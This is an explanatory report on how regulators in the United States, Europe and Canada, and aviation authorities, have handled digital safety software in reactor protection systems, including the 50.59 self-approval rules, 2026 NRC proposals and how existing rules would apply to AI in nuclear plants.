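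Owners could wait because the analog equipment still worked. Hunton and colleagues, who wanted to replace it, wrote that the existing safety systems had performed "admirably". The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* says that over 20 years the industry installed digital controls at most plants for turbines, feedwater and other equipment outside the safety systems, so distrust of computers can't be the main reason that protection systems stayed analog. Regulation is one difference between the two groups, but the financial return also differs. Better turbine and feedwater controls earn money by preventing shutdowns, while replacing a working protection system mainly lowers maintenance costs.

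These explanations reinforce one another, and three completed reviews are too few to separate their effects. The late decision probably did the most damage, because it added risk to an investment that already offered modest returns. Regulators can decide earlier and still require the diverse backup, as they do under the alternate review process.

Changing the rules has not been enough to persuade most owners. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) found that cooperation between industry and the NRC had largely dealt with the old licensing barriers, but said that the industry still had to overcome "continuing unease about licensing pathways" and uncertainty about costs. The report appeared before the NRC had decided on Limerick, so owners had little proof that the new process would work for a system of that size.

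### What the delay cost

The cost recorded most often is the upkeep of old equipment. Thomas and Scarola reported that suppliers of analog technology were disappearing, along with spare parts and technical support. Five years later, Hunton and colleagues wrote that the cost of sustaining the older systems was rising rapidly and could eventually make it hard to justify keeping some reactors open. Neither report gives an industry-wide total.

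In Schumacher's illustration, digital systems would save one plant $4 million a year and free the equivalent of 8 to 12 full-time workers, whose pay may already be part of that sum. At that rate, the 39-month Limerick review would have cost roughly $13 million in lost savings, or 8 percent of the project's budget. This probably overstates the effect of the review, because Westinghouse was still testing software a month before the approval. Constellation could not have installed the system until it was ready, even if the decision had come earlier.

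The effect on safety is harder to estimate. During the 1990s, Oconee had shutdowns and other disturbances because of weaknesses in its analog equipment, in which one fault could upset the whole plant. These events show the harm old technology can cause, but they do not measure the harm from slow approval of protection systems. Duke responded by adding digital redundancy to ordinary controls, such as those for the turbine and the rod drives. It began that work in 1998, ten years before the application that the NRC approved.

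The earlier comparison of Eagle-21 with analog equipment suggests that little safety was lost by delaying new protection systems, because the estimated failure rates were nearly the same. Nobody appears to have counted the accidents or dangerous failures that earlier upgrades would have prevented, or compared them with the failures that faster approval might have let through.

Other owners now plan to follow Limerick. Vistra, which owns the two-reactor Comanche Peak plant in Texas, has given initial approval to upgrade 22 instrumentation and control subsystems, some of them safety-related. Idaho National Laboratory, which prepared the business case, lists obsolete equipment, reliability, maintenance costs and a shortage of workers among the reasons.

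## How did other countries and the aircraft industry handle the same risk?

France, Canada and Britain put computers in charge of shutting down reactors well before Duke did at Oconee in 2011. Regulators in all three countries took seriously the risk that one software error could disable every channel, but they accepted different protections against it and different evidence that the software was good enough.

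### France

In 1984, Électricité de France (EDF), which owns France's reactors, started up the first of its 1,300-megawatt units at Paluel in Normandy with a digital protection system called SPIN. The system had four channels and two-out-of-four voting. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, describes how French regulators judged it.

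SPIN has a backup, though EDF originally added it because of hardware problems. In 1982 an estimate of accident probabilities showed that sensors and actuators were failing too often to meet the shutdown target of one failure in 100,000 demands. The backup has its own sensors and actuators, and it uses wired logic controllers instead of SPIN's microprocessors.

The backup covers only events expected at a reactor at least once in 100 years, and SPIN handles rarer accidents alone. The 1993 American policy made no exception for rare accidents, and the NRC did not allow one until 2023.

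EDF persuaded the regulator's technical institute that nobody could produce a meaningful failure rate for safety software. The regulators relied instead on the quality of the design, the development process and the tests, and treated operating experience as a bonus. Littlewood and colleagues worked out the reliability this implies. SPIN and its backup together would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 demands. In the rarer accidents, SPIN alone would have to fail no more than once in 1,000. By the formula given earlier, three weeks of failure-free tests on one rig could support the 1-in-1,000 figure, but nobody in France ran such statistical tests.

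By 1996 each of these French units had about one real trip a year and a false trip about once in ten years, and regulators rated the system "good". But at one real trip a year, 100 reactor-years without a failure would show only that the system fails fewer than about 3 times in every 100 times it is needed. The software had also reached its ninth version, mainly because safety margins had changed, which makes the operating record weaker evidence about the latest version.

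EDF had more trouble with the backup than with SPIN. For its next series of reactors, EDF chose a new computerized controller as the backup but had to abandon it because its software was too complex. EDF replaced it with a German control system that no nuclear plant had used before.

### Darlington

In 1982 the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro chose to rely entirely on software to decide when to shut down the reactors at Darlington, a new plant in Ontario. Darlington had two shutdown systems with different designs, so one set of software backed up the other. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility's successor, gives their size as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised concerns in 1987.

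Asmis, who directed the regulator's division that had to accept the software, recalls the problem in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. The board had a list of accidents and knew their consequences, but it did not know how software fails or how often. Redundancy did not help. Diversity seemed like a solution until the board found that developers working independently "correlate their errors", as Knight and Leveson's students had.

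The board therefore asked for a mathematical inspection, on the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers wrote tables that specified exactly what each shutdown system should do.
2. Analysts worked through the finished code and wrote a table for each subprogram, showing what outputs it produced from its inputs.
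3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and examined every difference to see whether it would change the system's behavior.
4. The regulator, the utility and the designer went through the results together, with an independent consultant in the chair.

The method is good at catching errors that testing tends to miss. If a programmer had written "less than 11.5" instead of "less than or equal to 11.5", as in the earlier example, the second set of tables would show no trip at exactly 11.5. Comparing the two sets would reveal the mistake without anyone having to guess which value to test.

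The plant was ready to start during this time, and Wassyng and colleagues call the delay extremely costly. The board granted a conditional license in 1990, about three years after raising its concerns. It was satisfied that the software was safe but allowed no changes to it, because judging any change would have required repeating the whole inspection. Ontario Hydro had to redesign both systems so that engineers could modify them safely, and developing and certifying the new versions took until 2002.

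Much of the expense came from leaving the inspection until the end. For the redesign, the utility and the regulator agreed on the documents and the method beforehand, and engineers checked each stage against the one before it. The regulator then chose one "slice" of the finished software and traced it from requirements to code. Wassyng and colleagues judge the method a lasting success. Wassyng had worked on the original verification, so this is partly an insider's judgment, and it is based more on how well the process worked than on any measured failure rate.

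### Sizewell B

Britain held that a regulator could credit software with some reliability, up to a fixed limit. Sizewell B, the country's first pressurized water reactor, began generating in 1995. A minister told Parliament that it had a computer-based primary system designed to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers (Hansard, 1989). Another minister explained that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the owner, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until inspectors had approved the safety case for the whole protection system (Hansard, 1990). Fuel loading was then due in December 1993, and inspectors assessed the system during construction.

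The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. Nuclear Electric set up its own independent team and used a code-analysis tool far more extensively than the French had. Unlike the French, the British also ran statistical tests.

British regulators would not normally accept a claim that a computer-based protection system failed less than once in 10,000 demands. For Sizewell B, Nuclear Electric claimed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the computer-based primary system and, for the most frequent faults, 1 in 10 million for that system and a simpler second system together. The combined figure assumes that the simpler system would fail in only 1 of every 1,000 cases in which the primary system had already failed. The claims for both systems depended on the failure rate assumed for common causes, not on random breakdowns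 (Daly and Orme, 1992, *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*).

A limit like this settles a question that American reviewers have to argue again for each application. However good the software is, a plant that needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 must have a second system. The British also gave software more credit than the NRC staff, who assume in their usual risk calculation that it is certain to fail.

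Operating experience cannot confirm the claim, because a single reactor that trips once a year would need about 30,000 years to supply enough failure-free demands. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that computers had worked successfully in safety-critical roles in several industries, but that there was far too little evidence to show that any system was free of dangerous design faults.

### The dispute over the EPR

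The EPR, a large reactor that the French company Areva designed for sale in several countries, was the hardest test of these positions. Finland's regulator, STUK, first questioned its control systems in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) followed in April 2009 and the French regulator, ASN, in October.

The design relied on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS, which Oconee also uses, ran the protection system. A Siemens platform, SPPA-T2000, ran much of the ordinary control equipment and served as the backup. In a 2009 letter to Areva and EDF, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*, the regulator, HSE, objected that the same company had originally developed both platforms, that they were heavily connected, and that less important systems could send commands to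 more important ones.

HSE also rejected the reliability figures. Areva and EDF had claimed 1 failure in 100,000 demands for Teleperm XS and 1 in 10,000 for the Siemens platform, and multiplied them to get 1 in a billion, which assumes that the two systems fail independently. The combined failure rate was also 100 times lower than the one claimed for Sizewell B, whose backup had no computers. As far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed its platform to nuclear protection standards. In the companies' own analysis, even somewhat lower reliability would have brought the estimated risk close to British limits.

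On November 2, 2009, the three regulators went public together. In ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), they wrote that the design did not comply with the principle that safety systems must be independent of control systems. They also said that each country could accept a different backup, and the outcomes did differ:

- **Britain.** Areva and EDF added a safety system without computers, lowered their reliability claims, made network communication one-way (from the protection system outward) and provided a hardwired control panel. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reported the settlement in late 2010, about a year and a half after the objection. HSE still wanted proof of the new system's diversity before it would allow safety-related construction.
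- **France.** ASN told EDF to duplicate some protection functions from the Siemens platform on Teleperm XS, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*. In ASN (2012), the regulator lifted its reservations, two and a half years after raising them.
- **Finland.** The Olkiluoto 3 reactor had a hardware backup, which HSE had cited as evidence that one was practicable. STUK did not approve the design until April 2014, more than five years after its first questions, and asked for more analysis of possible failures, as Dalton (2014), in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*, reported.

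An Areva executive had said in 2010 that Finland had validated the architecture that spring, so the company seems to have misjudged how much more STUK wanted. The project was by then about seven years late. Engineering News' *Olkiluoto 3 European pressurised reactor project, western Finland* describes approval of the control systems as the main cause of the project's recent delays. Changes to the plant's automation delayed its grid connection again in 2022.

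The French reactor, at Flamanville, shows that software doesn't explain every delay. ASN settled its objection in 2012, the year EDF had originally expected to finish the plant. Flamanville reached full power about 12 years late, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* lists faulty welds and reworked components among the causes.

Regulators from China, Finland, France, Sweden and Britain compared their reviews in *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), issued through MDEP, a program for sharing design reviews. None had found a significant problem with the Teleperm XS platform. They still considered backups effective, but only if the added equipment did not make the whole too complex to maintain. In their experience, common-cause faults came mainly from mistakes in maintenance and calibration, so adding another system may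 not make a plant safer. The American industry makes the same complaint, but it carries more weight coming from regulators. It does not address the concern about design faults that no event has yet triggered.

### How aircraft makers do it

Aircraft designers face a harder version of the problem, because something still has to fly the plane when its flight computers disagree. A reactor's computers can respond to a disagreement by dropping the control rods to shut the reactor down.

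Airbus chose diverse software for the A320, which entered service in 1988 and has two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written programs. Boeing considered diverse software for the 777 but decided against it, according to engineers whom Littlewood and colleagues interviewed. Academic experiments had made the industry doubt that separately written programs fail independently. Boeing also expected trouble managing three teams of developers and three of verifiers, then maintaining three versions. Somebody suggested that supposedly dissimilar versions in earlier aircraft had been up to 80 percent the same.

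The Boeing 777 has three flight-control channels, each with three lanes. The lanes in each channel use different processors and compilers to run essentially the same program. Boeing found about ten errors in each compiler, and none appeared in more than one. This is good evidence for using different tools, but doing so doesn't protect against a mistake in the program itself.

If all three channels fail, the aircraft switches to a direct mode, in which analog signals carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, bypassing the flight computers. A separate mechanical link controls the stabilizer trim and one pair of spoilers. Boeing's design is thus close to the NRC's fourth point, which requires manual controls that do not depend on the safety computers.

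Aviation regulators set their reliability target by starting from an accident rate of about one per million flying hours, allowing system failures to cause a tenth of accidents, and dividing that share among about 100 critical systems. Each system may therefore cause a catastrophe no more than once in a billion hours. The nuclear figure of one failure in 10,000 demands is closer to this than it looks. A protection system that meets it and faces one demand a year fails when needed about once in 88 million hours, roughly 11 times as often as the aircraft target allows. The larger difference, as Butler and Finelli's calculations implied, is that tests can support the reactor figure but not the aircraft one.

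The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges mainly how a company develops its software. The industry standard, DO-178B in the 1990s and DO-178C now, grades software by the harm its failure could cause. The top grade covers software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. DO-178B set more than 60 objectives, and about 60 percent of them concerned the process, such as planning and control of changes. Littlewood and colleagues noted that the belief that meeting the objectives was enough rested on practitioners' experience, with no independent evidence. When FAA reviewers find a fault, they treat it as a sign of a weak process and expect the company to close the gap that let it through.

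The FAA does not have the staff to check everything, so it appoints engineers employed by the manufacturer who report directly to the FAA. Four of them worked on the 777's flight controls. These engineers follow a project from the start but cannot rule on new technology. When Boeing proposed dissimilar software, the FAA itself had to decide. Boeing launched the 777 in 1990 and received certification in April 1995. The NRC spent about as long reviewing Diablo Canyon's protection system, although Boeing had been working on prototype flight controls since 1981.

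Littlewood and colleagues thought the engineers' inside knowledge outweighed the risk of divided loyalty. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes have made that judgment much harder to defend. One plane crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, each after flight software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. Congressional investigators later criticized conflicts of interest in the FAA's delegation to Boeing. The software worked as designed, so a second program written to the same requirements would probably have made the same mistake.

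### What the NRC learned from the comparison

In a 2022 paper asking the commissioners to loosen the diversity policy, Dorman said that staff had considered practice in other countries and industries. The NRC had reported its findings to Congress in December 2018, and Nuclear Plant Journal reprinted the report as *Other Industries' I&C Regulations* (2019). The report found that nuclear regulators everywhere recognized the need for diversity and defense in depth but accepted various ways to show that a plant had enough.

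Earlier NRC research on the aerospace, aviation, chemical and rail industries found no application directly like a reactor's, but most of their ways of using diversity were comparable. This weakens the claim that other industries have replaced diversity with better analysis. A 2020 study for the NRC likewise found that four other industries use risk estimates to supplement fixed rules, not to replace them.

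NRC staff saw two FAA practices they might borrow. One was to match the rules more closely to the consequences of failure, and the NRC's later guidance does grade its assessments by importance. The other was to use third-party certifiers for commercial equipment that plants want to use in safety systems. Congress had asked how others permit digital systems, but comparing rules cannot show whose rules led to fewer failures.

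### Did American caution cost or gain anything?

France's 27-year lead over Oconee overstates the difference between regulators. The first foreign systems all went into new plants.

| Plant | Digital protection in use from | New plant or replacement | Protection against a shared software failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluel, France | 1984 | New | Wired-logic backup for the more frequent events |
| Darlington, Canada | 1990 | New | Second shutdown system with different software |
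| Sizewell B, Britain | 1995 | New | Secondary system without computers |
| Oconee, United States | 2011 | Replacement | Diverse actuation for the injection pumps |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2022 | New | Hardware backup |

A company building a reactor has to buy a protection system, and by the 1980s a digital one was an obvious choice. American owners already had analog systems that worked, and few were building new reactors. The new reactors at Vogtle got a digital system and a separate backup, much as European ones would have. The date each country adopted digital systems therefore reflects when it built reactors at least as much as how cautious its regulator was.

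The American demand for diversity was not unusually strict either. It was stricter mainly in the range of accidents it covered. The NRC's commissioners accepted a digital backup, equipment below the highest safety grade, or an operator with enough time to act. France required a safety-graded backup. Britain's HSE pressed for a backup without computers, and Britain has kept that preference. When its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later assessed a Chinese reactor design, it approved of the hardware-based secondary system because it was diverse.

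The comparison supports the complaint about the timing of NRC reviews. French reviewers assessed the plans for checking SPIN's software very early, and the FAA's engineers join a project at the start. Canada moved to earlier reviews after a costly late inspection. The NRC normally waited for factory test results until it introduced its alternate process. But slow reviews were not unique to the United States, since Finland's regulator, STUK, took longer over Olkiluoto 3 than the NRC did over Limerick.

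It is harder to tell whether caution prevented an accident. No country that moved earlier is known to have had an accident because software disabled its reactor protection, so the United States cannot point to a foreign accident that it avoided by waiting. But those countries also kept diverse backups, so their records cannot show how digital protection would have performed without them. France's reliance on SPIN alone for rarer accidents comes closest to a test of this. A reactor should have such an accident less than once in 100 years, so in decades of operation SPIN has had few chances, if any, to fail in one.

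## Which digital changes may a plant make without asking first?

Oconee, Diablo Canyon and Limerick all needed license amendments for their digital upgrades. The NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C* notes that plants also make many smaller digital upgrades under 10 CFR 50.59, without asking the agency first. NRC guidance has discouraged owners from using that rule for the reactor protection system, but in November 2026 the agency proposed deleting the wording that does so.

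### The eight questions

Every plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment and analyzes the accidents it must withstand. Before engineers change anything the report describes, they check under the plant's own procedures that the new design is acceptable. They then use 50.59 only to decide whether the NRC must approve the change in advance. The NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) calls the rule "a threshold for regulatory review, not a determination of safety".

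Some changes drop out at once because they do not affect any function that the report relies on. For the rest, the engineers must answer eight questions in writing. Would the change:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident?
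4. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from a malfunction?
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel cladding, the reactor's cooling system or the containment?
8. depart from a method of analysis described in the report?

The owner needs a license amendment if any answer is yes, or if the change alters the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits and test schedules attached to the license. Otherwise the owner keeps the written answers for NRC inspectors and sends the agency a summary at least every two years.

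Software makes it hard to tell whether a malfunction could have a new result. Safety analysis reports usually assume that if one redundant device fails, the other will still work. But if both run the same program, one error could stop both, and the report may not have considered that. If plants applied the question literally, they would have to ask the NRC about almost all software in redundant equipment, because nobody can prove that a sizable program is free of errors.

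The Nuclear Energy Institute's general guideline on the rule, NEI 96-07, reads the question more narrowly, counting only malfunctions about as likely as those already in the report. The NRC endorsed the guideline in 2000. This reading works for pumps because plants have long records of pump failures. For software, engineers must judge how likely an undiscovered error is to cause a failure, and they seldom have the test results to do so.

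### A standard of "sufficiently low"

The industry wrote its first guideline on digital changes in 1993, and the NRC endorsed it in 1995. After the agency revised 50.59 in 1999, the NEI and the Electric Power Research Institute produced a new version, NEI 01-01, which the NRC endorsed in November 2002.

Under NEI 01-01, engineers may call the likelihood of a software failure "sufficiently low" if it is much lower than that of the single failures in the safety analysis report and comparable to that of shared failures the report leaves out, such as design flaws and maintenance or calibration mistakes. They then don't have to consider what the software failure would do.

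The standard is reasonable in principle. Two identical analog controllers can also share a design flaw, and one technician can miscalibrate both, yet the reports did not analyze those failures. Under NEI 01-01, a shared software failure should be no more likely than these. But nobody has measured either likelihood, so careful engineers can disagree about whether software meets the standard.

NRC inspectors later found that some plants had carried out and documented these evaluations inconsistently. The staff published a draft clarification in July 2017, rewrote much of it, and asked for comments again in March 2018. The NRC issued the final supplement on May 31, 2018. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, this followed more than three years of work with the agency and more than 50 public meetings.

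The supplement lets a plant justify a "sufficiently low" likelihood of failure with a qualitative assessment, a written judgment that needs no calculated failure rate. Engineers weigh the equipment's design, the quality of the process that produced it, and operating experience with similar equipment in similar conditions. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a very simple device that engineers can test thoroughly needs less operating experience. The assessment must contain enough detail for an independent party to check the reasoning.

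The NRC listed changes that plants could probably make without asking first, including digital relays, circuit breakers with embedded digital devices, voltage regulators for emergency diesel generators, and controls for chillers. It said the supplement was "not directed toward" replacing the reactor protection system, the engineered safety features actuation system or their internal logic, such as voting circuits, and that those changes would probably involve additional considerations.

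### Two chillers

In a hypothetical plant, either of two chillers can cool the control room. Each has its own analog controller, and spare parts are running out. The owner wants to replace both controllers with small digital ones of the same model, running the same program.

The engineers first look for ways one fault could affect both chillers. The new controllers have separate power supplies, no network connection and no other job, so they share only the program. The controllers don't affect radiation doses, design limits or methods of analysis, so the questions about those are easy. The other four questions, on accident frequency, malfunctions, new accidents and new malfunction results, all depend on how likely the program is to fail. Under the 2018 supplement, a single judgment that this likelihood is "sufficiently low" can settle all four.

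The engineers then collect evidence. The program is short, and the manufacturer has tested it in every operating mode. A hardware timer restarts the controller if the program freezes. One chiller normally runs while the other stands by, so the two copies rarely run under the same conditions at the same time. The manufacturer followed a recognized software standard, and thousands of identical controllers have run for years in hospitals and data centers. The engineers conclude that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely, write down their reasons and install the controllers without asking the NRC.

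A custom program would have no such record, and the engineers might not be able to reach that conclusion. They would then have to assume that both chillers stop. If the safety analysis report already covers the loss of both, perhaps because operators can open doors and bring in fans, the result is not new. The engineers still have to show that the change does not make a malfunction more likely.

For cases like this, the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2020) endorsed a newer industry guideline, Appendix D to NEI 96-07, with a two-part test. A plant needs an amendment if the failure would invalidate a basic assumption behind the existing evaluations, such as the assumption that only one redundant device fails, or if the safety analysis would no longer meet the limits in the report. If the imaginary plant's report assumes that one chiller survives, the owner has to apply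 for an amendment.

Earlier guidance told engineers to compare how a component or system could fail before and after the change. The NRC later also accepted evidence that the plant would still meet every applicable limit, as long as the limits came from the plant's own report and the documents that report relies on.

Suppose a plant's owner puts both chillers and the lubricating-oil coolers on one networked controller to save money. Under NEI 96-07, a change that reduces redundancy, diversity, separation or independence automatically counts as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. The owner would need the NRC's approval however good the software was.

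### Why protection systems seemed off limits

Section 50.59 does not exclude any system, so a plant could in theory have used it to replace its reactor protection equipment, but it would have had trouble justifying the change. In 2020 the NRC wrote that the 2018 supplement was the only guidance it had endorsed as a technical basis for calling a shared software failure sufficiently unlikely, and the supplement was not meant for protection systems.

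An owner who could not rule out the failure on those grounds would have to assume that it happened. Under the NRC's 2020 guidance, a change must not invalidate certain basic assumptions, including the assumption that reactor protection functions will be performed. A protection system that ran the same program in all its channels would therefore fail the test.

### The November 2026 draft

The NRC has proposed revising both the 2002 endorsement and the 2018 supplement (Federal Register document 2026-23629, publication date November 20, 2026). The draft has not changed the guidance that plants use. Comments are due 30 days after publication, and the staff will then decide whether to issue the revision.

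Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes language that, the NRC wrote, "gave a mistaken impression" that the guidance restricted digital changes to the reactor protection and emergency actuation systems under 50.59, including full replacements. The draft also clarifies that the qualitative assessment is meant to address common-cause software failures, and it encourages plants to use the latest guidance. The NRC had evaluated NEI 01-01 against a 1997 review plan.

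The agency is right that "not directed toward" is not a prohibition. Removing the phrase corrects that misreading, but it also opens the only endorsed method to the systems that the NRC set aside in 2018.

Even if the NRC adopts the draft, a project like Limerick's would probably still need an amendment. The Limerick project merges six systems on one platform, which reduces their separation, and a separate document, NEI 96-07, restricts such reductions. Constellation also asked to drop several manual tests, and a plant's technical specifications usually include such tests.

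The draft would matter most for like-for-like replacements, such as swapping an analog bistable for a digital card in each of four channels. This change is much smaller than Limerick's, but the argument for it is weaker than the one for the chillers. All four cards would receive nearly the same readings at once, so the owner could not claim that they rarely face the same situation.

### The executive order and the July proposal

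The NRC issued the draft while it was rewriting most of its rules. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to carry out a review and "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, according to a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026.

The agency's broadest response so far is a 550-plus-page proposal of July 1, 2026, to change how it licenses and oversees reactors. NRC officials estimated that it could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

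One of the proposal's 17 main provisions would change 50.59, though none is specifically about digital control systems. Plants could replace some analysis methods without approval if the NRC had approved their program for checking models. They could also use estimates of accident probability to show that a change increases risk only minimally. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the limits.

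| Yearly chance of | Most that one change may add | Most that the plant's total may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The limits on a single change are half those in the NRC's 2023 policy on common-cause failure. The plant must also maintain defense in depth and adequate safety margins.

This option is of limited use for software. The ACRS describes it as applying to the questions about how often accidents and malfunctions happen. A plant would still have to answer the question that is hard for software, which is whether a change could lead to a malfunction with a new result.

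The probabilities would not help much either. In the earlier example of a reactor trip after ordinary upsets, the added risk is 10,000 times the proposed limit if the software is assumed to fail. The owner would again need either other equipment to shut the reactor down or a software failure probability that is hard to support.

The July proposal covers software in Appendix T, a new set of quality rules that would be optional for plants that repeat an earlier design. The ACRS found that the software requirement covers safety functions in the accidents the plant is designed for, so it would miss digital equipment that is not formally safety-related but still matters for defense in depth. That equipment could include a lower-grade diverse actuation system.

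### Needless caution or weaker review?

The best argument for the November draft is that the old wording sorted changes by the system's name rather than by risk. It grouped a single digital card with one simple function with the replacement of a whole protection system, although the eight questions can distinguish the two. The Nuclear Energy Institute called the NRC's regulations "outdated and unwieldy" and blamed them for discouraging digital upgrades. The general guideline of 2000 was also blunt, since it required a full evaluation of any change in how operators control important equipment until the digital guidelines relaxed this.

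The loosening also began long before the executive order. In 2016 the commissioners gave the staff directions on modernizing the digital rules, and the 2018 supplement, the 2020 guidance and the 2023 policy all came out of years of work with the industry. The NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026) records Mike Franovich, an NRC executive, telling the committee in July 2026 that the commission had restricted 50.59 at its last major update because risk models and simulations were then immature. The committee supported the July proposal "at a high level".

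Critics of the change can point out that with an amendment, NRC reviewers examine the argument before the owner installs anything, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. A 50.59 evaluation provides neither, though inspectors may see the argument afterward. The ACRS noted that deciding whether a risk-informed change preserves defense in depth takes "significant qualitative judgment", which NRC staff now check when they review amendments. It recommended that early inspections concentrate on "licensee self-approvals".

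Turkey Point shows how such a judgment can go wrong. The 2018 supplement lists self-testing among the design features that make a failure less likely, but the self-test in Turkey Point's sequencers was part of a flaw that both design checks and full tests missed. Careful engineers could have written a convincing qualitative assessment of those sequencers.

The evidence of political pressure is mostly circumstantial:

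- The executive order told the NRC to consider only new risks when it reviews reactor designs that the Departments of Energy or War have already tested and authorized. The rule of October 2026 makes it easier for applicants to rely on those authorizations.
- During a lapse in federal funding, the NRC stopped normal operations but kept working on tasks under the order, along with critical health and safety functions.
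- The ACRS has narrowed its work to its legal duties since the order. It warned that the speed and breadth of the July proposal could leave contradictions in the rules.
- The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power, asked for 30 more days to comment because the proposal was so long.

In April, Nieh rejected the charge that other agencies now make the NRC's decisions, saying, "No other federal agency is going to tell NRC what decision to make" (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). He was talking about individual reviews, so his assurance does not answer the objection that the president's order set the direction of the rules.

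A stronger reason for concern is that the evidence about software has barely changed, and plant records still provide no failure rate for digital equipment. In 2022 the NRC staff refused to accept design techniques as a reason to treat software failures as less likely. That decision concerned risk-informed applications, but a qualitative assessment relies on much the same kind of argument. The November draft would let an owner make that argument for a reactor protection system without applying for NRC approval.

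The old exclusion was too broad, but the NRC could narrow it without dropping it. Its reviewers already require no further analysis of common-cause failure for devices simple enough to test exhaustively or designs with enough internal diversity. If the final guidance limited 50.59 changes in protection systems to such equipment, owners could replace simple cards without a long review, and the NRC would still review harder cases before the changes were made.

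## How are nuclear regulators treating AI now?

No NRC rule addresses AI by name. If a plant owner put a learned model into a safety system, NRC reviewers would judge it as software, under the digital rules already described. Since 2023 the agency has been studying where those rules don't suit AI well, but it does not appear to have issued any guidance specific to AI in plants.

Nuclear plants already use AI, mostly for paperwork such as finding and drafting documents. Some projects use it for advice, such as warning staff that a pump may be wearing out. Using AI to control reactor equipment is still experimental.

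### What the digital rules would require

The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* describes an AI algorithm as a program that has learned from data to recognize patterns, and a traditional program as one that follows specific written instructions. The diversity rules do not account for this difference.

To replace the trip logic in all four channels with copies of one trained model, an owner would need the full diversity and defense-in-depth assessment, with the model assumed to fail in every channel at once. The owner could not avoid this by testing every input, because the model would be far too complex. The change would also be hard to make under 50.59, because the qualitative assessment gives credit for simplicity and long experience in similar conditions, and a new learned model would have little of either.

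The NRC also expects deterministic behavior. A model can meet this condition only if its developers freeze it after training, so that it does the same arithmetic on the same readings. If it keeps learning in service, its response to a given reading may change from one month to the next.

None of these requirements apply to a document-search tool because it is not part of instrumentation and control. A model that adjusts ordinary control equipment would face lighter requirements than a protection system, unless it were connected to something more important.

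### Where the guides assume a person

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its regulations and guidance could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the NRC's rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the analysts checked whether somebody could use AI for the work each guide covers, whether the guide is flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gives reviewers enough help to evaluate it. They then looked for conflicts in the regulations.

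The final report, published in October 2024, identified 71 guides with potential gaps, about one in seven, in eight categories.

| Category | What the analysts found |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | Guides imply that a person does a task that AI could do |
| Special computations | Guides generally give reviewers too little help in judging calculations made with AI |
| Testing before startup | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions and cybersecurity |
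| Control room conditions | Guides aim to keep the room safe for people, which may matter less if nobody works there |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do the tests and write the reports (the largest category) |
| Safety software | Guides suit AI as well as they suit other software, but may need additions |
| Radiation safety | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals, whom language models might assist or replace |
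| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should still train on controls that AI runs, or how AI should hand control back to them |

Most regulations require that an action be completed without specifying who or what must do it, so replacing a person with AI would not usually violate them. The exceptions involve calculations. The rules on modeling emergency cooling and on the toughness of reactor metal require physics-based models, so a model learned purely from data would not qualify.

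The NRC sums up the result by calling the framework "generally sufficient". Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads this work, had earlier called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Both statements mean that the rules would rarely prohibit AI, but the answers to the analysts' third question showed that reviewers often would not know how to judge it.

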